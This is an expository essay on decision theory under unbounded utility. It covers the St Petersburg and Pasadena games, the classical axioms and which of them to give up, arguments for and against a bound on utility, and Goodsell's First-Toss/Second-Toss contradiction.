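# Unbounded utility and the principles of decision theory: which to keep and which to give up

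## Prospects, utility and the classical principles

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among risky options. Its standard rule is to rank options by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Under the hypothesis that philosophers call unbounded utility, there is no limit to how good or bad a result can be. Some gambles then have no expected utility, and several principles that decision theorists ordinarily take for granted contradict one another.

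Nicolaus Bernoulli described the best-known gamble of this kind, the St Petersburg game, in a letter of 1713. The modern theory rests mainly on two books, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by Leonard Savage. Neither book's theory allows a version of the game whose prizes have unbounded utility. Philosophers who want to allow it must revise part of the classical theory, but they disagree about which part.

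### Outcomes, states and prospects

In Savage's framework, an *outcome* is a way things might turn out, specific enough to settle how good it is. A *state* is a way the world might be in respects the chooser cannot control, such as the weather or the fall of a coin, and an *event* is a set of states. A *prospect*, or gamble, assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk without an umbrella, which yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a comfortable stroll in either case. Since a prospect may yield the same outcome in every state, theorists treat each outcome as the prospect that is certain to yield it, so that they can compare outcomes directly with gambles.

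Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as a prospect, even those that nobody could choose, such as a miserable wet stroll whatever the weather. So if there are outcomes of every level of goodness, there are also prospects that combine infinitely many of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern leave states out and describe a prospect by the probability it gives to each outcome. This is interchangeable with a description in terms of states only if those probabilities are all that matters about a prospect. Most theorists think they are, but some of the disputes over unbounded utility depend on whether that is right.

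The theory ranks prospects. "X ≿ Y" means that X is at least as good as Y. X is strictly better than Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, and the two are equally good (X ∼ Y) when X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. "Good" may mean morally good, good for some person, or desirable to whoever is choosing. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023), the fullest recent treatment of the subject, uses the moral reading by default, while the encyclopedia entry treats the ranking as one agent's preferences. Most of the structural questions are the same either way.

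### Measuring utility by gambles

A ranking of outcomes does not show how far apart they are. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. Bangkok could be nearly as good as Cardiff for them, or barely better than Amsterdam. The classical method is to find a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok then has utility 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

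The same idea extends beyond the two reference points. Fix an outcome with utility 0 and a better one with utility 1. Goodsell then defines the utility x of any other outcome as follows:

- For x of 1 or more, a 1/x chance of the outcome, and otherwise utility 0, is as good as a sure utility 1.
- For x from 0 up to but not including 1, the outcome is as good as an x chance of utility 1 and otherwise utility 0.
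- For x below 0, a 1/(1 − x) chance of the outcome, and otherwise utility 1, is as good as a sure utility 0.

An outcome has utility 1000 if a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, with utility 0 otherwise, is as good as utility 1 for certain. An outcome has utility −1 if a coin toss between it and utility 1 is as good as utility 0.

Utility in this sense measures how much a chance of an outcome adds to the value of a gamble, not an amount of money or pleasure. Someone who prefers £100 to a coin toss between £200 and nothing is not thereby averse to risk in utility. If getting nothing has utility 0 for that person and £100 has utility 1, then £200 has utility less than 2.

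### Expected utility, for simple prospects and in general

If a prospect yields outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u(o) is the utility of outcome o, its expected utility is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Suppose a gamble on two fair coins yields utility 4 if both land heads, −4 if both land tails, and 2 if they land differently. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the gamble's expected utility is 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × (−4) + 1/2 × 2 = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and it is as good as a sure utility of 1. The addition rests on the assumption that each possible outcome contributes to the gamble's value independently of the others.

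A *simple prospect* has only finitely many possible outcomes. Simple expected utility theory is the claim that simple prospects are ranked by their expected utilities, and the full theory extends this claim to every prospect that has a well-defined expected utility. Suppose a gamble yields utility 1 with probability 1/2, utility 2 with probability 1/4, utility 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is the infinite sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which converges to 2. The full theory therefore implies that the gamble is as good as getting utility 2 for certain. The simple theory doesn't determine the gamble's value, because the gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

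Textbooks tend not to separate the two theories. Goodsell builds the simple theory into almost every system in the dissertation but stays neutral on the full one, because it also assumes that infinitely many contributions can be added up at once. That assumption is open to doubt once utility is unbounded.

### Unbounded utility is not infinite utility

Utility is *unbounded* when every outcome has a finite utility but there is no finite limit on how high or low utilities go. Similarly, every whole number is finite, but there is no largest one.

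Unbounded utility differs from infinite utility in the order of two quantifiers. Utility is unbounded above when, for every probability ε above zero, there is some outcome such that an ε chance of it outweighs a sure utility of 1. A smaller ε may require a better outcome. An outcome of infinite utility would be a single outcome that meets this condition for every ε. Pascal's wager depends on infinite utility. Pascal took eternal life with God to be infinitely valuable, so that any chance of it would justify wagering on God's existence.

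Goodsell sets infinite utilities aside for simplicity, without denying that they exist, and also assumes that every real number is the utility of some outcome. The problems below all arise with finite prizes.

### The St Petersburg prospect and its variants

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that takes n tosses, the player receives utility 2ⁿ. Bernoulli's original game had prizes in money, and a player for whom extra money matters less and less can assign that game a modest value. The player can't lower the game's value this way when the prizes are in utility, because utility already reflects how much the prizes matter. The table gives the game and three variants, all using the same coin.

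| Prospect | Tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss n (1/2ⁿ) | Sum for the expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2ⁿ | 1 + 1 + 1 + … |
| Sweetened St Petersburg | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2ⁿ + 1 | 3/2 + 5/4 + 9/8 + … |
| Alternating St Petersburg | −2 | 4 | −8 | (−2)ⁿ | −1 + 1 − 1 + … |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −(−2)ⁿ/n | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … |

None of the four has a finite expected utility. The sums for the first two grow without bound, while the running total for the third alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

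*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced the Pasadena game. In the order of the table, its sum converges to ln 2 (about 0.69). But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so reordering the terms can produce any total. Taking two negative terms after each positive one, for instance, halves the sum. Nothing in the game makes one order the right one, so it has no expected utility. The paper also described the Altadena game, which adds one unit to every Pasadena prize. Altadena looks clearly better than Pasadena, but it has no expected utility either, so the two games can't be compared that way.

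Another variant, the symmetrical St Petersburg prospect, splits each chance of 1/2ⁿ equally between a gain of 2ⁿ and a loss of 2ⁿ. Its gains and its losses, weighted by probability, each add up to infinity.

If the St Petersburg prospect is given the value infinity, it correctly ranks above any finite utility, but it also ties with the sweetened version, which pays exactly one unit more however the coin falls. A coin toss between a St Petersburg ticket and nothing gets the value infinity too, because half of infinity is infinity, so a half chance of the ticket would be as good as the ticket. Infinity cannot be the value of the alternating, symmetrical or Pasadena prospects, since their gains and losses both diverge.

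*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that a finer scale of infinite numbers would not help either. If the St Petersburg game is cut off after n tosses, paying nothing if tails has not yet come up, the shortened game is simple and has expected utility n. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is better than a sure prize of utility n, for every n. But a sure prize worth more than every finite utility is better than the full game, which is sure to pay only a finite amount. Every sure prize is therefore either too small or too large to be the fair price of a ticket.

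The St Petersburg prospect is therefore also better than every outcome it could yield, so a player who learns the result is bound to be disappointed. Savage's axiom P7 excludes such cases, and he recognised that it conflicts with unbounded utility.

### The classical principles

Theorists who cannot rely on expected utilities turn to the principles from which the classical authors derived them, and to a few others that naturally go with them. Below, X, Y and Z are prospects, P is probability, and u(X) is the utility that X turns out to yield.

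*Transitivity* is the principle that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa. The usual defence is the money pump, in which a person whose preferences form a cycle accepts a series of trades, pays for one of them, and ends up with the original item and less money.

*Totality*, or completeness, is the principle that of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other (X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X). It implies, for example, that of two flats to rent, either one is better or they are equally good. This principle is more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where it is unclear that one outcome must be at least as good as the other.

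Savage's central principle relies on comparing prospects given an event. X is at least as good as Y *given E* if X would be at least as good as Y if both were changed to yield utility 0 whenever E does not occur. The *sure-thing principle* is that if two prospects are equally good given an event, their ranking depends only on what happens if the event does not occur. In symbols, if E has probability strictly between 0 and 1 and X ∼ Y given E, then X ≿ Y exactly when X ≿ Y given not-E. For example, if two plans for Sunday both end in the same café when it rains, the better plan is the one that is better when it doesn't rain.

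Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *independence* is the counterpart for probabilities. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. That is, for any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≿ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z. For example, if an opera ticket is better than a football ticket, then a raffle for the opera ticket is better than a raffle for the football ticket with the same odds and consolation prize.

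*Stochastic equivalence* connects Savage's framework with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if they give the same probabilities to the same utilities. Formally, if P(u(X) ≥ t) = P(u(Y) ≥ t) for every number t, then X ∼ Y. For example, winning £10 if a fair coin lands heads is as good as winning £10 if it lands tails.

There are two dominance principles, which are easy to confuse. Under *statewise dominance*, a prospect X is better than a prospect Y if X is certain to turn out at least as well as Y and has some chance of turning out better. Formally, if P(u(X) ≥ u(Y)) = 1 and P(u(X) > u(Y)) > 0, then X ≻ Y. For example, a lottery ticket that comes with a free coffee for winners is better than the same ticket without the coffee. By this principle, the sweetened St Petersburg prospect is better than the plain one.

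*Stochastic dominance* ranks more pairs of prospects than statewise dominance does. One prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed each level of utility and more likely to exceed some level: if P(u(X) > t) ≥ P(u(Y) > t) for every t, with a strict inequality for some t, then X ≻ Y. Winning £10 if a die shows three or more is better than winning £10 if a coin lands heads, since the chances are 2/3 and 1/2. Statewise dominance does not rank these bets, because the die bet may lose when the coin bet wins. Statewise dominance and stochastic equivalence together imply stochastic dominance, so anyone who rejects stochastic dominance must reject at least one of them.

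According to the *Archimedean principle*, which many authors call continuity, probabilities can offset any difference in value between prospects, however large: if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1. For example, people who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain, but the gain would not be worth it if the chance of death were high enough.

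Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, separates this principle from a weaker one that applies only when X, Y and Z are sure outcomes. The weaker principle is compatible with unbounded utility, but the stronger one fails if there is a St Petersburg prospect and dominance holds. Let X be that prospect, Y a sure outcome with utility 1 and Z a sure outcome with utility 0. A mixture gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. If p is zero, the mixture is worth 0. If p is above zero, the mixture is better than a p chance of the game cut off after n tosses, which is worth pn, and pn exceeds 1 when n is greater than 1/p. So no value of p makes the mixture worth exactly 1.

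Repeated use of Savage's sure-thing principle covers any finite number of events. The last principle, the *countable sure-thing principle*, extends it to an infinite sequence of events. Let E₁, E₂, E₃, … be events of positive probability, exactly one of which must occur. If X ≿ Y given each Eₙ, then X ≿ Y; and if also X ≻ Y given at least one of them, then X ≻ Y. For example, if taking the train is better than driving for every possible number of cars on the road, then it is better even when you don't know how many there are. The name comes from Russell and Isaacs; Franz Dietrich and Christian List call a similar principle event-wise dominance.

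### Orthodox and radical responses

Each of these principles is attractive, but they cannot all be true if utility is unbounded. Goodsell sorts the responses that accept unbounded utility by how much of the classical theory they preserve. An *orthodox* response extends the theories of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern with small changes, on the ground that most of their principles are strongly supported whether or not utility is bounded. A *radical* response gives up a principle that the classical theory treats as basic.

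Goodsell's own theory, DTU, exemplifies an orthodox response. It keeps transitivity, totality, the sure-thing principle, stochastic equivalence and both forms of dominance, and gives up the countable sure-thing principle and the Archimedean principle for prospects. Goodsell later published the theory in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Goodsell places the work of Dietrich and List, the joint work of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and a 2014 theory by Kenny Easwaran close to DTU.

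Goodsell's list of those who "endorse or explore" radical departures is longer:

- Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane reject stochastic equivalence, as do Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne.
- Terrence Fine and Nicholas Smith question whether a prospect guaranteed to turn out better must be better.
- Lara Buchak rejects the sure-thing principle, as does Smith.
- Petra Kosonen, who works on tiny probabilities of vast value, also appears on the list.

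The boundary is a matter of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the same theory of Easwaran's as "a more radical departure" than its rivals, because it starts from dominance rather than expected utility. Easwaran also allows some prospects to go unranked, as do Mark Colyvan and Christopher Meacham. Goodsell regards this loss of totality as a concession, though probably a milder one than losing stochastic equivalence or dominance.

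Nobody who accepts unbounded utility keeps all the principles, so the dispute is over which to give up. Goodsell takes the existence of a consistent orthodox theory as a sign that the radical theories are unnecessary. Russell and Isaacs doubt that the orthodox theory gives up little. They think the best arguments for Savage's sure-thing principle support the countable version almost as well, and they would sooner give up unbounded utility.

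## Reasons to think utility unbounded, and ways to deny it

The classical principles conflict only if utility is unbounded, so one way to keep them all is to deny that it is. Unboundedness is a strong claim about value. Suppose a future in which humanity flourishes has utility 1, and one in which an asteroid kills everyone has utility 0. If utility is unbounded, some outcome is so good that it would be worth giving up the certainty of the flourishing future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of that outcome, even though the asteroid would otherwise kill everyone. Goodsell, who defends unbounded utility, admits that this may seem implausible. Tarsney gives a personal example, in which someone chooses between a hundred good years for certain and a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of an even better life, with instant death otherwise. Tarsney thinks most people would judge the hundred years the more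 rational choice, however good the better life might be.

### Lives and years without limit

The usual argument for unbounded utility starts from something valuable that could exist in any amount. Early theorists of gambling used money, and in effect assumed that doubling the money doubles its utility. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 that gaining a thousand ducats matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. Money is also only a means to other things. Happy lives and happy years are better candidates.

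Total utilitarians hold that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. If one happy life has a welfare of 1, a million such lives have a total welfare of a million. Total utilitarians generally also think 100 happy years contain twice as much welfare as 50. So if utility is proportional to total welfare, it is unbounded as long as there could be any finite number of happy people, or one person could live happily for any finite time.

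Total utilitarianism is controversial, but much weaker assumptions also make utility unbounded. Suppose utility equals the square root of the number of happy lives, so a hundredfold increase in lives brings only a tenfold increase in utility. Utility still passes any level b once there are more than b² happy lives. A St Petersburg game could offset the slower growth by paying 4ⁿ happy lives after n tosses, which gives a utility of 2ⁿ. For utility to be bounded, the total value of extra lives has to level off, like the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that giving priority to the badly off, or counting equality as a further good, does not automatically produce such a limit.

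### A chocolate bar against 99n lives

Goodsell's main argument is directed against the possibility that the value of extra lives levels off. Goodsell learned the argument from Caspar Hare and credits it to a 1999 paper by Vann McGee, who used the length of a happy life instead of the number of lives. But McGee drew a different conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his paper as an argument that utility ought to be bounded.

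Suppose there is a limit to how much utility happy lives can contribute. Then for some number n, the utility contributed by n happy lives is already very close to that limit. Goodsell compares four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary life | One person lives, happily | 0 |
| Solitary life with chocolate | The same, but the person gets one extra chocolate bar | 1 |
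| n survivors | Of 100n babies, n go on to live happily and the rest die painlessly | b |
| 100n survivors | All 100n babies go on to live happily | at most b + ε |

The two solitary lives fix the zero and the unit of the scale. The number ε is much smaller than 1, because n happy lives are so close to the limit that the other 99n can add almost nothing. Now consider two gambles on a fair coin:

- *Chocolate* yields the solitary life with chocolate on heads and n survivors on tails.
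- *No Chocolate* yields the plain solitary life on heads and 100n survivors on tails.

Their expected utilities are

Chocolate: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × b = (1 + b)/2

No Chocolate: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (at most b + ε) = at most (b + ε)/2.

Chocolate is therefore better by at least (1 − ε)/2, which is nearly half the value of a chocolate bar. For example, if the limit is 1,000,000 and saving n lives is worth 999,999.9, Chocolate is worth 500,000.45 and No Chocolate at most 500,000. Anyone who accepts the limit and simple expected utility theory must prefer a half chance of a chocolate bar to a half chance of saving 99n people. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the argument can then use a larger n.

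Goodsell makes a similar point with rescues. Suppose a half chance of saving ten people is better than saving one person for certain. There are n groups of ten, and a rescuer can either save one person from each group or toss a single coin to decide whether everyone lives or everyone dies. For each group considered alone, the coin toss is better. But if saving n people is close to the upper limit on utility, a half chance of saving all 10n is worth only about half as much, so the rescuer should save one person from each group and let the other nine die.

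A defender of the limit could reply that human intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. Both sides can use this reply. Beckstead and Thomas mention it in defence of unbounded utility, to explain why taking enormous risks for enormous prizes might seem wrong without being wrong. The reply seems somewhat weaker against the chocolate argument, which involves only even chances. Although 99n people are hard to imagine, we can easily see that their lives matter more than a chocolate bar.

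### Putting a limit on utility

Savage accepted a limit on utility anyway, as did Barry Nalebuff in a 1989 article on the two-envelope puzzle, a relative of the St Petersburg game. Goodsell traces this strategy back to Daniel Bernoulli. But Bernoulli's formula made utility grow with the logarithm of money, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit.

Orthodox and radical responses both accept unbounded utility. A third position is that utility is bounded, which keeps all the principles of decision theory by giving up a claim about value. If every utility lies between −B and B, every prospect has an expected utility in that range, and ranking prospects by expected utility satisfies every principle in the previous section.

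This includes the countable sure-thing principle, provided that probabilities add up over infinitely many events. The expected utility of X is then the sum

P(E₁) × (expected utility of X if E₁ occurs) + P(E₂) × (expected utility of X if E₂ occurs) + …,

which converges because utility is bounded. If X is at least as good as Y given each event, no term in the sum for X is smaller than the matching term for Y, so the total isn't smaller either. If X is strictly better given one of the events, the total is strictly larger. With unbounded utility both totals may be infinite, and larger terms no longer guarantee a larger total. Russell and Isaacs favour a limit because they think the countable principle is worth keeping.

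Beckstead and Thomas describe the drawbacks of a limit on utility, starting with a story in which a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

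There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

- *Recklessness* is the view that for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better.
- *Timidity* is the view that a slight drop in the probability of a payoff sometimes cannot be offset by any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
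- *Non-transitivity* is the view that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Under expected utility theory, unbounded utility leads to recklessness. If a sure payoff has utility v, then for any probability p above zero, however small, some other payoff has utility greater than v/p, and a chance p of that payoff is worth more than the sure one. Bounded utility leads to timidity, because a payoff close to the bound cannot get much better, so no improvement makes up for a lower chance of getting it.

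Refusing one of the devil's trades may seem acceptable, since even a slightly lower chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. But a limit on utility requires the same refusal when the prize was unlikely from the start. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine will be switched on and save 1,000 lives. Engineers can redesign it to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it will fail once switched on and save only 999. They can redesign it again to save 100,000, or 998 if it fails, with the same chance of failure. Each redesign looks like a clear improvement. After a thousand of them, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it fails. If the utility of saving 1,000 lives is within 1% of the limit, the final machine is worse than the original, so at least one redesign made things worse. If the limit is higher, the same problem arises for a machine that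 starts by saving more lives.

A limit also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If the universe already contains enough happy lives to be near the limit, then relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that such help could be trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. Merely possible lives elsewhere can matter too. Suppose that n happy lives might exist in another galaxy. One option would create n lives here with a tiny probability, and only if the distant lives do not exist. The other would create a trillion times as many lives here, with a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant lives do exist. If n lives are close enough to the limit, the first option is better. Russell (2021) examines this argument in *On Two Arguments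 for Fanaticism*, and some of the principles that support unbounded utility in this way also conflict with it.

The limit can also require extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life are almost as good as extra years can get. One gamble on a fair coin gives either those years or an hour of misery. A second gamble on the same coin gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The extra second of misery can then matter more than the additional happy years, which makes the first gamble better. Some theorists say instead that the value of the years has no limit, but a rational person is averse to risk in value itself. Since utility measures how chances of outcomes affect the value of a gamble, this view still limits utility, and the first gamble is still better.

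A limit on utility also doesn't rule out every long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory on which the past was terrible. A policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good may be worse than one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. This is because, if the past was good, the world is already so near the limit that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) that a very high limit can also give much the same verdicts as unbounded utility. For example, if the limit is a trillion times the utility of a good life, a two-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome near the limit is better than a good life for certain.

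These examples all concern a limit on how good things can get. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

They do not conclude that utility is unbounded, however, because recklessness has problems of its own. For any payoff x₀, a reckless person can find a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, then x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of each xₙ is then better than any payoff it could yield. This argument uses transitivity and dominance but not expected utility theory, so people who accept recklessness on other grounds face a St Petersburg game too.

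### Ruling out the gamble

A theorist can also accept that there is no limit to the utility of outcomes but deny that any single gamble has prizes of unbounded utility. Every gamble could then have an expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes this form, as does Richard Jeffrey's in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). This approach requires giving up Savage's assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states is a prospect.

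Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because they pretend to have "an indefinitely large bank". He accepted that utility might be proportional to happy years of life, but nobody can guarantee any number of those on the toss of a coin either. Michael Huemer has defended a similar position.

Goodsell replies that the game doesn't require an honest bookmaker. The player only needs to assign some probability to being paid, and this probability can shrink as the prize grows, so long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose the bookmaker pays a prize of 2ⁿ with probability 1/n, and the player otherwise gets utility 0. The n-th prize then contributes 1/2ⁿ × 1/n × 2ⁿ = 1/n to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. If the probability of payment is 1/n² instead, the sum converges and the problem disappears, but Jeffrey gave no reason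 to think that trust must fall that quickly.

The gamble could also arise without a bookmaker. If utility grows without limit with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's solution requires the number of happy lives that will ever exist to have a finite expected value, whatever anyone does. Goodsell argues that the number of happy lives is physically not so different from the total mass of gold, and that it would be optimistic to infer from decision theory that the expected mass of gold is finite.

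Goodsell concedes that coin tosses could determine what happens to unboundedly many lives only if some outlandish theological hypothesis is true. But a small probability of such a hypothesis is enough, provided it doesn't depend on how the coins land. Whether ordinary actions have undefined expected utility is partly a question of physics, and Goodsell would rather decision theory not depend on the answer.

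### Treating what someone knows as certain

Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) rules out the gamble by appealing to the ideas that knowledge should guide action and that people know a lot of non-trivial things. On the resulting view, which Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting, people should treat whatever they know as certain and then maximise expected utility. Goodsell takes Hong to hold that people always know some upper and lower limit on what a gamble will yield. For instance, a player might know that a fair coin will not land heads 100 times in a row. The chance of a longer game is then 0 instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each of the first hundred prizes contributes almost exactly 1 to the game's expected utility, so the game is worth about 100.

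Goodsell attributes the same view to Martin Smith, but Smith's argument in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* is about abnormality rather than improbability. Smith thinks people may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough. A fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy would be abnormal, because something would have to go badly wrong. But if a lottery put someone to death when the one marked ticket came up, that draw would be as normal as any other, so nobody would be entitled to ignore the risk of death, however many tickets there were. It is unclear that this view lets people ignore long St Petersburg games, since a run of 100 heads seems no more abnormal than any other particular sequence of 100 tosses.

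Goodsell doubts that we should assign probability 1 to everything we know. Even if the player knows in advance that the coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, seeing tails on the third toss makes the player more certain of it, which would be impossible if the probability were already 1.

Goodsell's other objection concerns a dart thrown at a board, apparently at random. If the dart has probability 1 of hitting one of some finite set of points, then it would be rational to stake everything on that outcome in return for a chocolate bar. If that is absurd, then there are infinitely many separate regions E₁, E₂, E₃, …, each with positive probability. A gamble that pays utility 1/P(Eₙ) when the dart lands in Eₙ then has infinite expected utility, because each region contributes P(Eₙ) × 1/P(Eₙ) = 1. To exclude this gamble, Hong and Smith would have to show that it is never available when the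 regions have those probabilities. Goodsell sees no reason to expect such a neat match between what people know about where a dart will land and the prizes that depend on it.

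## The contradiction between unbounded utility and the classical principles

Savage's axiom P7 requires the value of a prospect to lie within the range of its outcomes' values. For example, a holiday that is certain to be at least pleasant and at most wonderful can't be worse than a pleasant one or better than a wonderful one. The St Petersburg prospect violates this axiom because it is better than each of its possible prizes.

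Someone who accepts unbounded utility could drop P7 and accept the certainty of disappointment. But Goodsell points out that the problem also arises in choices between gambles. Suppose there are two St Petersburg tickets, each with its own coin, and one of them pays an extra unit of utility whatever happens. The ticket with the bonus seems clearly better. Yet once its holder learns what it pays, whether 3 or 1,025, the holder would rather have the plain ticket, as long as nobody has tossed the plain ticket's coin yet. The plain ticket is worse overall, but better given every possible result of the ticket with the bonus. The countable sure-thing principle does not allow this, and with a slightly different pair of tickets the principle leads to a contradiction.

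### Counting from the first toss or the second

Someone tosses a fair coin over and over. The *First-Toss* prospect is the ordinary St Petersburg prospect, which pays 2ⁿ if the first tails comes on toss n. The *Second-Toss* prospect uses the same rule but starts counting at the second toss. If the coin lands heads, heads, tails, First-Toss pays 8 and Second-Toss pays 4. If it lands tails, heads, tails, First-Toss pays 2 and Second-Toss still pays 4.

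By stochastic equivalence, the two prospects are equally good. Each has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on, and it shouldn't matter which tosses produce these chances.

The countable sure-thing principle gives a different answer. Let Eₙ be the event that, starting from the second toss, the coin takes n tosses to land tails. Given Eₙ, Second-Toss pays exactly 2ⁿ. First-Toss pays 2 if the ignored toss was tails. If that toss was heads, the whole run lasted n + 1 tosses, and First-Toss pays 2ⁿ⁺¹. These two cases are equally likely, so given Eₙ, First-Toss is worth

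1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2ⁿ + 1.

| n | Chance of Eₙ | First-Toss if toss 1 is tails | First-Toss if toss 1 is heads | Value of First-Toss given Eₙ | Second-Toss given Eₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 32 | 17 | 16 |

First-Toss is better by one unit in every row, however far the table continues. One of the events must occur unless the coin lands heads forever, which has probability zero. So First-Toss is strictly better than Second-Toss by the countable sure-thing principle, which contradicts the verdict that they are equally good.

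The values 3, 5, 9, 17 are also the prizes of the sweetened St Petersburg prospect. The countable principle therefore implies that First-Toss is exactly as good as a Second-Toss ticket with one unit of utility added to every prize, while stochastic equivalence implies that it is as good as a Second-Toss ticket with nothing added.

### The seven assumptions

We can compare the prospects within each row without assuming expected utility theory separately. Take n = 3. The event E₃ has a chance of 1/8, so comparing the prospects given E₃ means setting both to utility 0 the other 7/8 of the time. Second-Toss then gives a 1/8 chance of utility 8, which by the definition of utility is as good as utility 1 for certain. First-Toss gives a 1/16 chance of utility 16, which is also as good as a sure utility 1, plus a 1/16 chance of utility 2. First-Toss is therefore better if this extra chance is better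 than nothing. It must be, because eight such chances make up a 1/2 chance of utility 2, which is as good as a sure utility 1, and they could not add up to that if each were worth 0 or less.

With this step filled in, the contradiction depends on seven assumptions, which Goodsell lists. The first four come from Savage.

- *Preordering* combines transitivity with the trivial claim that every prospect is at least as good as itself. It links the comparisons within a row into a chain.
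- *Totality* turns "the extra chance of utility 2 is not worth 0 or less" into "it is better than 0". Without totality, it might be neither better nor worse.
- *Prospect richness* is the assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states is a prospect. It ensures that First-Toss and Second-Toss exist.
- *The sure-thing principle* allows the comparison within a row to set aside the part that the two prospects have in common.
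- *Unbounded utility* supplies the outcomes with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on.
- *Stochastic equivalence* makes First-Toss and Second-Toss equally good. It is also needed within a row, so that every 1/16 chance of utility 2 has the same value.
- *The countable sure-thing principle* is needed only at the end, to get from all the rows to a ranking of the whole prospects.

### A derivation with weaker assumptions

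Two of these assumptions, stochastic equivalence and totality, look especially doubtful when prospects have infinitely many outcomes. Some, such as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, reject stochastic equivalence and in particular deny that First-Toss and Second-Toss must be equally good. Easwaran, Lauwers and Meacham think totality fails for such prospects. Other philosophers, including Caspar Hare and Miriam Schoenfield, have raised problems for stochastic equivalence when some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other.

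Goodsell therefore restricts both principles to simple prospects whose possible outcomes can all be ranked, and again derives a contradiction. The argument that First-Toss is better than Second-Toss still works, because every comparison within a row involves only finitely many outcomes, but the claim that they are equally good needs a new argument.

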